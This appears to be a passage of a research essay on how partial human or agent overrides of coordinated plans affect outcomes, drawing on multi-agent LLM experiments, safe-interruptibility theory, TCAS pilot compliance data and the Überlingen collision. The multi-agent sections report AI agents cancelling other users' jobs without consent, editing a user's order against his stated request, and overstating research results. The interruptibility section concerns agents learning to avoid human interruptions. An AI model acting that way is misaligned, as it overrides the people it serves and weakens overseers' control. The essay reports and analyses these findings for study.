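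Studies usually find that human involvement helps. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) cites several systems that performed better with a person involved than autonomously. One of them, *Magentic-UI* (2025), treats the user as a member of the agent team. The user can take over the web browser partway through a task, and the interface then prompts them to tell the agent what they changed. Without that step, the agents might continue with a plan that no longer fits.

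### When people join part of the work

*AutoResearchClaw* (Liu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) came closest to a direct test. Its agents turn a research idea into a finished paper in 23 stages, and the experiment varied where humans gave input. The table shows five of the seven arms, each run on the same ten topics, with papers scored from 1 to 10.

| Human input | Valid papers | Average score |
|---|---|---|
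| None | 8 of 10 | 4.03 |
| Early only (literature, hypotheses, experiment design) | 8 of 10 | 4.28 |
| Late only (analysis of results, draft, final check) | 6 of 10 | 5.08 |
| Early and late, at six decision points | 8 of 10 | 7.27 |
| Every stage | 10 of 10 | 5.19 |

Teams of AI agents scored higher on average with every kind of partial human input than with none. The experiment did not measure how people would have scored alone, but whatever their score, no mixture was worse on average than both people alone and agents alone.

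However, the effects of early and late human input depended on each other. The interaction term is 4.03 + 7.27 − 4.28 − 5.08 = 1.94 points. Early input could make an experiment feasible, as when it cut a design from 240 conditions to 60, but it did not stop the agents from overstating their results later. Late input could correct those claims but not supply missing evidence.

The average scores appear to leave out invalid papers. Counting those as zero would give averages of 3.22 with no input, 3.42 with early input, 3.05 with late input and 5.82 with both. Early or late input alone then makes little difference, and late input alone scores slightly lower than no input. One more valid paper could reverse the order of those last two.

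The result for input at every stage is also hard to interpret. Each arm received the same input at the stages it covered, so the main difference was a series of extra approvals. Liu and colleagues argue that approvals at unimportant stages add noise, but a loss of about two points seems large for extra approvals alone, and with ten topics some of it may be due to chance.

*HAS-Bench* (Wu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to play the human. It compared an agent working alone, an equal partnership, and a condition in which the simulated human volunteered information at a fixed point. With GPT-4.1 as the agent, the success rate on coding tasks was 39.1% alone, 52.2% in partnership and 63.5% with volunteered information. On research tasks, the corresponding rates were 13.3%, 66.7% and 70.0%.

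The last step helped on average. It solved 27 tasks that the partnership had failed, but 13 that the partnership had solved now failed. Wu and colleagues classify these 13 failures as premature interventions or redundant and distracting input. They ran each task once, so some of the 13 may have failed by chance. They defined a human-driven arm but did not run it. GPT-4.1 is also well behind current models.

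*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) studied real people, 248 of them, but with a single agent. The agent wrote a step-by-step plan for an everyday task, such as booking a flight, and then carried it out in a simulation. Some participants could edit the plan, some could correct the agent's actions during execution, and others could do both or neither.

Whether editing helped depended on whether the plan was already correct. In the alarm-setting task, where the plan was correct, accuracy fell from 95% with no human involvement to 75% when people could edit only the plan. In the currency exchange task, where the plan was flawed, the same change raised accuracy from 0% to 10%. The averages across the six tasks were as follows.

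| | Agent executes alone | Person can correct execution |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's plan unchanged | 54% | 53% |
| Person can edit the plan | 47% | 56% |

People who took part in only one stage did worse than people who took part in neither or both. The interaction term was 10 percentage points, and the gap between taking part in neither stage and taking part in both was 2. The theory predicts this pattern when human and automated decisions are mixed. A person who edits a plan and then leaves can't fix the problems the edit causes later. But editing the plan had no significant effect on average accuracy, and people who took part in both stages still relied on the agent, so their results don't show how people would do without it.

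*When Should We Orchestrate Multiple Agents?* (Bhatt, Kapoor and colleagues, 2025) provides a contrast because its tasks were independent. Eighty people answered mathematics questions and could hand any question to an AI or to another person. Those who chose freely were right 58% of the time, compared with 60% for unaided people in a separate pilot and about 52% for the AI alone, averaged over three levels of difficulty. Their accuracy fell between the other two, as one would expect when a bad choice on one question cannot affect another. Accuracy rose to 65.2% when people who made a mistake had to hand over the next question at the same level.

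### One coordinator or one agent for each user

In the largest relevant experiment, no humans overrode the agents' decisions. Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, studied what happens when several people each send their own agent to use a shared resource. They wrote 77 scenarios in four environments and tested up to five models in each. In one arm, a single coordinator agent served every user. In another, each user had a separate agent, and the agents could send each other messages. In the third, users had separate agents that could not send messages. The 74 scenarios from three of the environments form a benchmark called MAMUBench.

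In the first environment, between 4 and 16 researchers share an overnight budget of AI tokens, the units in which providers meter a model's output. In one scenario, the budget is 100 million tokens. Nadia needs 72 million for tests that will decide a product launch, Viktor wants 54 million for a paper, Omar wants 72 million for routine checks, and Rosa wants 90 million for a job that could wait until Friday. One plan within the budget would finish all of Nadia's tests and half of Viktor's runs, but Omar's and Rosa's agents would have to drop their jobs.

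With Claude Opus 5, the coordinator achieved 64% of the best possible value, averaged over the 25 scenarios. Teams that could talk achieved 30%, and silent teams 7%. With the smaller Claude Sonnet 5, the figures were 32%, 12% and 2%.

Large teams did badly partly because most agents did nothing. As teams grew from 4 to 16 agents, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that ever acted fell from 66% to 10%. Lower scores were also associated with starting late and, more strongly, with using tokens on jobs that never finished.

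For both models, the gap was smaller in a simulated clinic, where agents had to fit urgent patients into a full calendar by moving routine appointments. When each patient's facts arrived over several calls, Opus 5 teams booked the urgent patient and rebooked the displaced one in 70.2% of cases, compared with 84.6% for the coordinator. In 80% of the cases the teams missed, some agent had all the necessary facts by the end, so passing on information was usually not enough. Opus 5 teams did better without direct messages, succeeding in 81.0% of cases compared with 69.5% in matching runs with messages, perhaps because they could still coordinate through shared patient notes.

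### When agents override each other

In the token-budget environment, any agent could cancel any job. GPT and Qwen agents cancelled or shrank other users' jobs without consent about four to seven times per run. Sonnet 5 agents did so 0.59 times per run on average, and Opus 5 agents never did. Runs where agents did this usually scored higher than runs of the same scenario where they didn't.

This is probably because every job started automatically and the budget could not cover them all. Suppose four jobs each need 40 units and draw equally on a budget of 100. Each gets 25, and none finishes. If an agent cancels one job at the start, the other three get about 33 each and still none finishes. If it cancels two, the remaining two get 50 each and both finish. The default involved little coordination for an override to disrupt, which is one of the conditions that favour overriding.

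This comparison doesn't prove that takeovers raised the scores, because the experimenters did not assign takeovers at random. The score also measures only the total value of finished work, so it leaves out the reasonable complaint of a user whose job disappears overnight without warning, even if the group gains.

Overrides had a different meaning in the personal-assistant environment, where agents shared a food order or a booking. In one scenario, four colleagues have $92 for dinner. Darius, who has coeliac disease, has told his agent that two gluten-free sides, costing $15.40, are enough, so that the others can eat properly. An order that respects his choice costs $91.90, so an agent that upgrades his dinner has to take something from a colleague's.

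Paliskara and colleagues counted an edit as an override if it violated such a request and made that user's order worse. Depending on the model, 65% to 77% of team runs had at least one override, and one Sonnet 5 run had 519. Opus 5 teams met the request in 44% of runs, compared with 88% for the coordinator. For Sonnet 5, the figures were 37% and 75%.

Overrides broke users' requests by definition, but agents often reversed them, so overrides may not explain most of this gap. Among runs that included an override, the request was intact at checkout in 45% of Opus 5 runs and 36% of Sonnet 5 runs, almost the same as the rates for all team runs. Paliskara and colleagues say they have not shown that overrides caused the gap.

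Unread messages have a stronger link to failure. In 94% to 99% of completed runs, someone had sent the request to the agent that placed the order. But messages arrived only at an agent's next turn, and the request had reached the ordering agent's context in 47% to 67% of runs. The team met the request 56% to 68% of the time when it had reached that agent, compared with 19% to 36% when it had not. An ordering agent that had not received the request was in much the same position as a pilot who cannot see which instruction the other crew is following.

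### What repaired the teams

Paliskara and colleagues tested that explanation by rerunning failed personal-assistant runs with one change at a time. Some runs succeeded when repeated without any change, so the changed reruns should be compared with unchanged ones.

| Change to the team | Opus 5 | Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45.5% | 30.3% |
| Only a lead agent may place the order | 47.4% | 29.4% |
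| Nobody may place the order with messages unread | 73.1% | 62.3% |
| The same block, plus notes and sign-off for each person's items | 78.9% | 72.0% |

Requiring whichever agent placed the order to read the messages first helped a lot, but giving one agent sole authority over the order made almost no difference. Written rules helped less reliably than required reading. In new runs, telling agents to consult each other before changing someone's items raised the success rate from 44% to 58% for Opus 5 and from 37% to 61% for Sonnet 5. Agents still made more than 90% of override edits to another user's items before that user's agent had sent any message.

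A lead agent was much more useful for the token budget. It had no jobs of its own and told the others how to divide the tokens. Teams with a lead beat teams without one at every size, by between 13 and 57 percentage points, even when the lead could only advise. With an added instruction to rank jobs strictly by value, teams with a lead also beat the coordinator in groups of four and eight, but not sixteen. That comparison favors the lead, because it was warned against equal shares, while the coordinator was told only to do its best for everyone.

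The merge-queue environment helps to separate the effect of leadership from that of shared priorities. Four agents each had a software fix to test and merge before a release deadline, but there wasn't enough testing time for all four fixes. On the hardest of the three scenarios, Opus 5 teams achieved 65% of the best possible value and Sonnet 5 teams achieved 55%. Adding a lead with no guidance lowered the results to 38% and 44%. When the lead and all the agents knew the release manager's order of priority, and the lead dropped the last fix at the start, the results rose to 95% and 96%. Opus 5 agents that knew the order but had no lead did just as well, at 97%. These last figures come from only about five runs each, but the differences are large.

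Clearer instructions also improved the agents' results in the clinic experiment. Paliskara and colleagues told the agents not to substitute advice or a later date for an urgent appointment, to act on what they heard from other callers, and to make the booking before ending the call. The success rate rose from 70.5% to 95.3% for Opus 5 and from 65.3% to 91.8% for Sonnet 5, and both models did better than the coordinator. Because the coordinator did not receive these instructions, the result shows that separate agents can work well together but not that they are better than a single agent.

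### How far this applies to people

Applying these results to human override is an inference, because the agents that changed each other's orders and cancelled each other's jobs were all AI systems, and the users were scripted messages. A human supervisor would also have authority that the agents lacked, so agents might stop and adapt to a person's correction when they would ignore or undo one from a peer.

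Teams of AI agents might also dilute a person's correction. Pappu, El and colleagues (2026) found in *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back* that teams of language models performed worse than their best member, by up to 41.1% on machine-learning benchmarks, even when told which member was the expert. The teams tended to average expert and non-expert views, and larger teams did so more. The experts in the study were AI agents, but a team that treated a person's correction as one more opinion could also produce a compromise that nobody had proposed.

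A second obstacle is that the teams in *Worse Together* had no joint plan for a person to override. Each agent began with its own user's request, so the results show how much worse outcomes are when agents fail to coordinate, not when someone overrides part of a coordinated plan. In a closer test, the coordinator would choose a plan, and a person would replace some of its instructions while separate agents carried out the rest. Researchers could then compare the result with following the full plan and with letting people divide the resource themselves. This test could use the existing scenarios with few changes.

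### Partners trained on copies of themselves

Researchers had encountered a related problem earlier in Overcooked, a cooperative video game in which two cooks share a small kitchen. The cooks put onins in a pot, wait for the soup, then plate and serve it. They earn points together and can easily block each other. Micah Carroll, Rohin Shah and colleagues used a simplified version of the game in their 2019 paper *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*.

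Researchers trained some agents by self-play, in which an agent practises only with copies of itself. These agents scored very well together but much worse with people. An agent trained with a model of human play, built from recorded games, did better with people than the self-play agents did.

Self-play had worked in competitive games such as Go, and Carroll and colleagues explained why it may not work in cooperative ones. In a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, an agent that prepares for a perfect opponent does at least as well against a weaker one. In a cooperative game, an agent that expects a perfect partner may rely on help it won't get, such as by waiting at the counter for an onion that its human partner doesn't plan to pass.

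Two excellent players can fail if they have learned different conventions, just as the two airliners collide when each crew follows a different good plan. An agent trained with copies of itself has no reason to learn what to do when its partner follows a different convention.

In *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data* (2021), DJ Strouse and colleagues trained an agent with a varied population of self-play partners, including earlier, less skilled versions of each partner. The agent worked better with people than agents trained by ordinary self-play did, and its training needed no recordings of human games. In 2025, Kunal Jha and colleagues varied the kitchens instead of the partners. Their agents practised on a very large number of generated layouts and became better at cooperating with unfamiliar partners, including people.

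These experiments support training agents to work with partners who depart from the plan. They don't establish that a mixed team does worse than both an all-agent team and an all-human team, because they usually compare different agents paired with people and don't include an all-human pair.

### Interruptions that change what other agents learn

When agents keep learning while people supervise them, an override can have effects long after it ends. Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong studied how to keep a single learning agent from treating human interruptions as part of its task and learning to avoid them. In *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017), El Mahdi El Mhamdi, Rachid Guerraoui and colleagues analysed the problem for several agents, where interrupting one can also change what the others learn.

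Suppose two warehouse robots, A and B, meet at a double doorway. They earn 10 points if they take different lanes and nothing if they take the same one. A normally goes left, so B should go right. Then a supervisor starts sending A right in 60% of encounters. B now earns an average of 4 points by going right and 6 by going left, so if it records only its own moves and rewards, it learns to go left. When the supervisor stops intervening, A goes left again and the robots block each other until B relearns.

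El Mhamdi and colleagues proposed two requirements for avoiding such effects. The agents must be able to keep exploring every situation and combination of actions despite interruptions, and how an agent learns from a given experience must not depend on how often people interrupt.

How to meet the second requirement depends on what each agent can observe. If B records both robots' moves, it learns that different lanes earn 10 and matching lanes earn 0. Interruptions change how often B sees each combination but not its reward. This approach works if B's learning rule ignores how the robots chose their actions. Q-learning, a standard method, has this property because it values the next situation by the best action available there, not by the action an interrupted agent takes.

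Such a rule isn't enough if B records only its own moves, because the interruptions affect B's rewards but B can't detect them. El Mhamdi and colleagues solve this by signaling every interruption to all the agents and having them discard the affected experience. B then learns only from encounters in which A chose freely, and it continues to go right.

This protects what B learns, but the interruptions can still do harm while they last. If the supervisor keeps sending A right 60% of the time, B earns an average of 4 points by going right and would earn 6 by going left. Under Grand-Clément and Pauphilet's approach, B would adapt to the supervisor's habits rather than discard the evidence about them. The two approaches no longer conflict if B records both robots' moves and can see A's lane before choosing its own, because B can then earn 10 points whether or not the supervisor intervenes.

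## Field records: how pilots and company staff depart from automated advice

Pilots and company staff often depart from automated advice, but the records seldom show whether this broke a coordinated plan. In most of the encounters EUROCONTROL has studied by radar, only one aircraft received an advisory. In most company studies, staff could change one decision with little effect on the others. These records are therefore better evidence of how often people override automated advice, and how well they judge when to do so, than of how outcomes change when people follow only part of a coordinated plan.

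### What radar shows about pilots

*The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs, TCAS mode selection* (Michalski and Drozdowski, 2022, for EUROCONTROL) analysed 12 months of radar recordings from the busiest part of European airspace. The recordings covered more than nine million flight hours and over a million encounters in which two aircraft came near each other. In 1,084 of these encounters, at least one aircraft received a resolution advisory (RA). The analysis covers the 1,176 first RAs that lasted at least 8 seconds, since a shorter one may end before the pilot can respond.

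The strict method compares an aircraft's vertical speed 8 seconds after the advisory with the speed that TCAS required. In the 1,032 cases it could assess, crews followed the advisory in 38%, responded too weakly in 24% and did the opposite in 34%. *TCAS Needs Your Help!*, a reminder from the international associations of pilots (IFALPA) and air traffic controllers (IFATCA), quoted only the 38% and the 34% and called the trend alarming.

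The share of crews that flew the wrong way was probably less than a third. Of the 348 responses classed as opposite, 315 were to an advisory to level off, which TCAS typically gives to an aircraft that is climbing or descending quickly toward its assigned altitude. If an aircraft is climbing at 2,100 feet per minute when TCAS issues this advisory, a pilot who responds exactly as TCAS assumes starts to slow the climb after 5 seconds. At 8 seconds, the aircraft is still climbing at about 650 feet per minute. The strict method ignores the starting vertical speed, so it can class this response as opposite.

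Michalski and Drozdowski therefore added a method that allows for reaction time. It calculates the vertical speed the crew could have reached by then, with a tolerance of 300 feet per minute. In the example, any vertical speed below about 950 feet per minute counts as following the advisory. A response counts as opposite only if the vertical speed has changed by more than 300 feet per minute in the wrong direction since the advisory began. The table shows the results of both methods for the 1,029 advisories to climb, descend or level off.

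| Response after 8 seconds | Strict method | Reaction-time method |
|---|---|---|
| Followed | 38% | 55% |
| Too weak | 24% | 31% |
| None | Not a category | 9% |
| Opposite | 34% | 1% |
| Excessive | 4% | 4% |

The reaction-time method is a better guide to what crews were trying to do. But it is lenient in one respect, because a crew that keeps climbing at full speed when told to level off counts as not responding rather than as doing the opposite. Michalski and Drozdowski think the strict method may overcount opposite responses but say confirming this would require data recorded on board the aircraft.

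Whether these figures are reassuring depends on the method. Arino and colleagues' failure probabilities, which gave a risk ratio of 386% for a wrong-way crew, allow a rough calculation. Suppose one crew always responds promptly and the other behaves like the crews in the radar data, with a weak response treated as a slow one. The strict figures then give a risk ratio of about 134%, which means the risk would be higher with TCAS than without it. The reaction-time figures give about 9%, and the 1% of crews who go the wrong way account for about two fifths of that remaining risk.

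Compliance was worse for the 270 advisories to climb or descend. By the reaction-time method, crews followed 31% of them, responded weakly to 39%, did not respond to 23% and did the opposite in 3%. The same rough calculation gives a risk ratio of about 20%. Slow reactions don't explain all of the non-compliance. Of the 35 crews who had not responded to a climb advisory after 8 seconds, none had begun to comply 4 seconds later. By then the advisory had ended for 13 crews, another 20 were still not responding and 2 had started to move the wrong way.

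Crews also responded poorly when TCAS revised its instructions. In 29 cases the second advisory strengthened or reversed the first, and by the strict method crews responded too weakly or the wrong way in 18 of them. The sample is small, but these advisories matter a great deal for coordination because a reversal is the usual remedy when one crew ignores its advisory.

Airline crews failed to respond to advisories or did the opposite in 7% of cases, compared with 18% for crews of business aircraft. An airline crew that follows every advisory can therefore still face very different risks depending on which type of operator is flying the other aircraft.

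### How close the aircraft came

Michalski and Drozdowski also compared vertical miss distances. They kept only cases with a single advisory in which the aircraft passed within one nautical mile horizontally and 1,000 feet vertically. The results for advisories to descend, classified by the strict method, were as follows.

| Response | Mean vertical miss distance | Range | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|
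| Followed | 407 feet | 327 to 548 feet | 4 |
| Too weak | 295 feet | 50 to 646 feet | 12 |
| Opposite | 60 feet | 50 to 69 feet | 2 |

The simulations would predict this order, but 18 cases are too few to establish it, and the reaction-time method moves one of the two opposite responses into the "no response" group.

Unlike crews told to climb or descend, crews told to stop climbing passed farther from the other aircraft on average when they were classed as doing the opposite (872 feet) than when they followed the advisory (615 feet). Most of the crews classed this way had actually just responded late, and many would have levelled off 1,000 feet from the other aircraft even without the advisory. The encounter itself can therefore affect both the crew's response and the miss distance, so the averages for climb and descend advisories are hard to interpret too.

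None of these figures shows whether a mixed response was worse than both alternatives. That would require an estimate of how far apart the same aircraft would have passed without TCAS, which Michalski and Drozdowski left outside the scope of their study. Flights without working TCAS are too few to provide a comparison. In 14 days of the same recordings, 1,715 airline flights had TCAS switched off, out of service or not installed. At the average flight length in the data, they total about 3,300 flight hours. TCAS issued a first advisory only about once every 7,200 flight hours, so the expected number of relevant encounters on these flights is less than one.

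A more basic obstacle is that both aircraft received advisories in only 172 of the 1,084 encounters. In the other 912, TCAS instructed only one crew, so there was no second instruction for that crew's response to contradict. The study does not report compliance separately for the 172 coordinated encounters. If each crew failed to respond or went the wrong way 10% of the time, the rate across all advisories, and the two crews acted independently, about one coordinated encounter in five would include at least one such crew, or roughly 33 encounters in the year.

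### Whether pilots ignore the harmless advisories

Low compliance would matter less if pilots ignored TCAS only when there was no danger. In *A Bayesian Network Model of Pilot Response to TCAS Resolution Advisories*, Londner and Moss (2017) examined whether this was so, using 80,955 encounters recorded by radars near large American airports between 2008 and 2016. They counted a pilot as responding if the aircraft reached at least 400 feet per minute in the advised direction within 15 seconds. These advisories call for 1,500 feet per minute, but pilots met even the lower threshold only 56% of the time.

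Some of the reasons pilots don't follow advisories are understandable. The response rate was 45% when the two aircraft were approaching parallel runways and 62% otherwise. On parallel approaches, pilots can often see the other aircraft, and obeying a climb advisory means abandoning the landing. Pilots were also reluctant to reverse direction, responding only 29% of the time when an advisory told them to climb while they were descending or to descend while they were climbing. Londner and Moss cite an earlier analysis in which 51% of American advisories occurred while the aircraft were safely separated by 500 feet of altitude.

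But simulations by Londner and Moss suggest that pilots sometimes fail to follow advisories in dangerous encounters as well as harmless ones. They simulated nearly four million dangerous encounters under several assumptions about how pilots respond. In one version, every pilot who received a climb or descend advisory had the same 66% chance of responding. In another, they estimated a separate chance for each encounter from features such as the distance between the aircraft and whether the pilot had to reverse direction. The collision risk was higher in the second version because pilots were less likely to respond in the encounters that would have been most dangerous without TCAS.

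This also means the rough risk ratios above may be too low, since they assume that a crew's response is unrelated to how dangerous the encounter is. Even so, the risk ratio stayed below 40% in every version that Londner and Moss simulated, so TCAS still removed most of the risk. Their simulated pilots either followed the advisory correctly or did nothing. None flew the opposite way, the response most likely to make the outcome worse than having no TCAS.

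### What pilots say about their reasons

Radar records what an aircraft did but not why. EUROCONTROL's *TCAS RA not Followed* (2017) reports an online survey of 3,800 pilots. Of the 1,321 who said how many advisories they had received in the previous five years, 194 recalled at least one they could not follow or did not follow precisely. EUROCONTROL estimated that pilots had not followed about 229 of at least 2,048 advisories, or 11%. Earlier estimates ranged from 1% to 35%, partly because they defined "not followed" differently.

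The most common reason for ignoring TCAS, given in 45% of 131 answers, was that the pilot could see the other aircraft or was avoiding it by eye. Another 15% said the advisory ended before they could respond, and 11% said they were too close to the ground. Only five pilots, or 4%, cited a conflicting instruction from a controller, as in the example of the two airliners, although this may be an unusually dangerous reason to ignore TCAS.

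EUROCONTROL considered about 38% of the departures potentially legitimate, including those near the ground, but did not accept seeing the traffic as a valid reason. A pilot who sees the traffic has information that TCAS lacks, which normally favours an override. However, IATA (the airlines' trade association) and EUROCONTROL warn in *Performance Assessment of Pilot Compliance with Traffic Collision Avoidance System Advisories* (2022) that the aircraft a pilot can see may not be the one that triggered the advisory. Pilots can also misjudge the height of the right aircraft. EUROCONTROL describes a regional jet pilot who received an advisory to climb but descended because he saw an ultralight aircraft and judged that it was already above him. It was 200 feet below, and the two aircraft passed 200 feet apart vertically and 0.07 nautical miles apart horizontally. The ultralight had no TCAS, so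 this was a misjudgement about one aircraft rather than a failure of coordination.

Visual contact probably explains why 46% of the advisories that pilots did not follow came below 3,000 feet, compared with 13% of those they followed. It can't be the whole explanation, because Michalski and Drozdowski found that crews often failed to follow climb and descend advisories at high altitudes too, where it is harder to see other aircraft in time.

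The survey supports the reaction-time method's most important result, that pilots rarely manoeuvre in the opposite direction to an advisory. When pilots did not follow an advisory, they made no manoeuvre 46% of the time, manoeuvred less than required 35% of the time, more than required 13% of the time, and the opposite way 6% of the time. Opposite responses were therefore about 0.6% of all advisories, close to the 1% in the radar data and far below 34%. Pilots reported making no manoeuvre or going the wrong way for about 6% of advisories, compared with 10% in the radar data. Some difference is to be expected, because pilots chose whether to take part and were reporting their own breaches of procedure from memory.

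Aircraft recorders may provide better data. IATA's *SIRM Insights* describes an analysis of TCAS events from April 2022 to March 2024 that used data shared by airlines, though participation was low. IATA also planned to add measures based on the reaction-time method to its data-sharing service in 2025.

### A near miss that fits the theory

*TCAS RA Survey* describes a EUROCONTROL case over Switzerland in June 2011 that closely resembles the example of the two airliners. An Airbus A319 was descending toward a Raytheon 390, a small business jet that was climbing to 27,000 feet. Air traffic control told the A319 to stop its descent at 27,000 feet and later told the business jet to descend to 26,000. If both crews had complied in time, the A319 would have stayed above the business jet.

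TCAS advised the reverse arrangement, in which the A319 would continue down and the business jet would continue up, so that they would cross. The A319's crew followed TCAS. The business jet's crew also followed it at first, but 9 seconds after the advisory they received the controller's instruction and began to descend, so both aircraft were now descending. The controller realised what was happening and told the business jet to follow TCAS, but only 6 seconds before the aircraft were closest. They passed 50 feet apart vertically and 0.6 nautical miles apart horizontally.

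EUROCONTROL concludes that the change of course greatly reduced the separation between the aircraft, so mixing TCAS advice with the controllers' instructions was worse than fully deferring to TCAS. Whether it was also worse than full manual control is less clear. The controllers' plan was consistent but late, and EUROCONTROL does not reconstruct what would have happened if both crews had followed it without TCAS. With vertical separation at 50 feet, the manual plan could hardly have done worse vertically, but it might still have come too late to prevent a near miss.

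### Merchants and forecasters

Companies make similar decisions thousands of times and can measure the results, so they can test overrides in ways that are not possible in aviation. However, most of these decisions do not need to fit together, so the tests are less informative about coordinated decisions.

Kesavan and Kushwaha (2020) ran an experiment with a car parts retailer, described in *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power*. Merchants overrode 71.24% of the software's recommendations, which reduced profitability by 5.77%. But their overrides increased profitability for growth-stage products, whose sales were still rising quickly. Past sales are a poor guide to such products, so the merchants may have known something useful that the data lacked.

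The 5.77% loss is relative to following the software, so it shows that mixing recommendations with overrides was worse than full deference, but not how the merchants would have done without any recommendations. There is also little reason to attribute the loss to poorer coordination. If a merchant rejects advice about a brake pad, the advice about a wiper blade for a different car is about as good as before. Products may compete for space or money, but they are much less closely connected than two aircraft on a collision course. The difference between growth-stage and other products suggests that the loss depended on the quality of the merchants' judgement.

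The retailer could therefore let merchants override advice on growth-stage products and follow the software on the rest, keeping the gains and avoiding most of the losses. This policy would be riskier if the recommendations formed a joint plan.

In *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments*, Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues (2009) studied demand forecasting, a task in which decisions depend even less on one another. They collected more than 60,000 forecasts and outcomes from four companies where staff adjusted software predictions. In three of the companies, the adjustments improved accuracy on average. Large adjustments tended to help more, while small ones often did harm. Raising a forecast was less likely to improve it than lowering it, which suggests staff were too optimistic.

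Changing one product's forecast does not affect the accuracy of another's, so the harmful adjustments must have been bad in themselves. A company could avoid many of them by discouraging small changes. A study of forecast errors could still miss a coordination problem further along. Suppose a planner correctly raises the forecast for bicycles from 100 to 120, and the factory orders 120 frames but still only 200 wheels. The study would count the override as a success, even though the factory can build only 100 bicycles and has 20 spare frames.

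### Store managers and warehouse packers

In some companies the decisions do affect each other, and the people overriding the software may be the ones who notice. Van Donselaar, Gaur and colleagues (2010), in *Ordering Behavior in Retail Stores and Implications for Automated Replenishment*, studied 19,417 product-store combinations at five supermarkets where software advised managers when to reorder each product. The managers consistently moved orders from busy days to quieter ones.

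Suppose the software schedules three deliveries for Saturday, each of which takes 10 hours to unpack, but the staff have only 20 hours to spare. Each order makes sense alone, but together they leave a third of the goods in the stockroom. A manager who moves one delivery to Thursday solves the problem. This override improves coordination because it accounts for the staff time the products share, which the software ignored.

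The analysis by Van Donselaar and colleagues suggests that managers improved on the software by considering handling costs and the extra sales from better-stocked shelves. The researchers then used the managers' behaviour to design a new way of adjusting the automated advice. This method took account of the dependence between orders that the managers had noticed, and it spread the work more evenly than they did, with similar average stock levels.

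*Predicting Human Discretion to Adjust Algorithmic Prescription* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) examines a decision whose parts depend more on one another. Software at Alibaba's warehouses specified which items workers should pack, in what order and in which box. Workers departed from these instructions for 5.8% of packages, which increased packing time. Some workers had better information than the software, as in the earlier example of foldable items. Others found the instructions too hard to follow exactly or preferred not to follow them.

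The instructions for one package are a coordinated decision, because an arrangement that fits one box may not fit another. But workers often switched to a larger box, which has room for everything the smaller one would have held. This wastes space and time, though the worker can still follow the rest of the plan. The worker can also see all the items and rearrange them, unlike a pilot, who cannot see what the other crew has been told to do. A mistake with one package hardly affects the others.

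Sun and colleagues used machine learning to predict which packages workers would move to a larger box, then changed the instructions for those packages in advance. Alibaba randomly assigned orders to the old or the new software. The new software reduced the share of targeted packages that workers moved to a larger box from 29.5% to 23.8%, and reduced average packing time for targeted packages by 4.5%. This is a practical version of Grand-Clément and Pauphilet's proposal to choose advice that works well given how people will respond to it. Alibaba could predict when workers would depart from the instructions because it had records of a great many packages, whereas TCAS issued only about 1,250 first advisories in a year of traffic over the busiest part of Europe.

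## Accident investigations: Überlingen in 2002 and Japan in 2001

On 1 July 2002, an airliner and a cargo aircraft collided at night near Überlingen in southern Germany, killing all 71 people on board. An air traffic controller had told one crew to descend, and TCAS had told the other to descend. Seventeen months earlier, two Japan Airlines aircraft carrying 677 people had nearly collided in the same way. Investigators recorded both encounters in enough detail to allow a rough estimate of what would have happened if a crew had acted differently, which radar studies seldom show.

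### The last 50 seconds over Überlingen

The airliner, a Tupolev 154, was flying from Moscow to Barcelona with 69 people on board. The cargo aircraft, a Boeing 757, carried two pilots. Both were cruising at 36,000 feet on paths that crossed almost at right angles. For *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), Germany's Federal Bureau of Aircraft Accidents Investigation (BFU) reconstructed the encounter from flight recorders, radio recordings and the Tupolev's TCAS memory.

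At 21:34:42, both TCAS units warned their crews of traffic. The aircraft were 10 nautical miles apart and closing at about 710 knots. Seven seconds later, the controller in Zurich told the Tupolev's crew to descend to 35,000 feet and to hurry because of crossing traffic. Before the controller had finished speaking, the instructor in command of the Tupolev told the pilot flying to descend.

The controller's message ended at 21:34:56. At that moment, the Tupolev's pilot pushed the controls forward, and both TCAS units issued resolution advisories. The Tupolev's crew heard "climb, climb" and the Boeing's crew heard "descend, descend". The Boeing's captain switched off the autopilot within about two seconds and began to descend.

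In the Tupolev, a copilot with no official duties on the flight pointed out that the TCAS instruction was "climb". The instructor replied, "He is guiding us down," meaning the controller, and the copilot asked whether they should descend. At 21:35:02, the pilot flying pulled the controls back and the descent stopped getting steeper. The BFU thinks he was adjusting the rate of descent rather than starting to follow TCAS. A second later the controller, who had received no reply, repeated his instruction. This ended the discussion, and the pilot pushed the nose down again.

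At 21:35:10, TCAS told the Boeing's crew to descend faster, and they did. At 21:35:24, it told the Tupolev's crew to climb faster, but only the copilot remarked on it. The aircraft collided at 21:35:32, at 34,890 feet. The Tupolev's TCAS memory contained these distances and rates of descent, rounded here:

| Seconds before collision | Distance apart (nautical miles) | Tupolev's descent (feet per minute) | Boeing's descent (feet per minute) |
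|---|---|---|---|
| 36 | 7.1 | 160 | 0 |
| 28 | 5.5 | 1,070 | 380 |
| 22 | 4.3 | 1,870 | 1,460 |
| 16 | 3.1 | 2,230 | 2,050 |
| 10 | 2.0 | 2,210 | 2,700 |
| 5 | 1.0 | 1,770 | 2,450 |

The Tupolev started down first and was still slightly lower about 9 seconds before the collision. But the Boeing was by then descending faster, as TCAS had instructed, and caught up. If the Boeing's crew had obeyed the first advisory but ignored the second, they would have passed roughly 400 feet above the Tupolev, judging by the recorded heights. They had no way of knowing this, and the BFU found that they had reacted correctly. But once the Tupolev's crew had departed from the joint plan, the Boeing's crew increased the danger by obeying the second advisory.

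The TCAS units did not reverse their advisories because the aircraft never met the reversal conditions described earlier. Engineers had developed a change to the reversal logic before the accident. In its analysis for the investigators, EUROCONTROL found that this change would have separated the aircraft if the Boeing's crew had followed the new advisory.

### The three outcomes at Überlingen

EUROCONTROL's specialists also simulated the encounter with both crews following their first advisories. The BFU reports that this would have ensured safe vertical separation but does not give the distance. As a rough estimate based on the Boeing's actual response, it would have descended about 700 feet at 1,500 feet per minute by the time the aircraft crossed. A similar climb by the Tupolev would have put them up to 1,400 feet apart, or somewhat less if TCAS had eased its advisories once they were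 safe.

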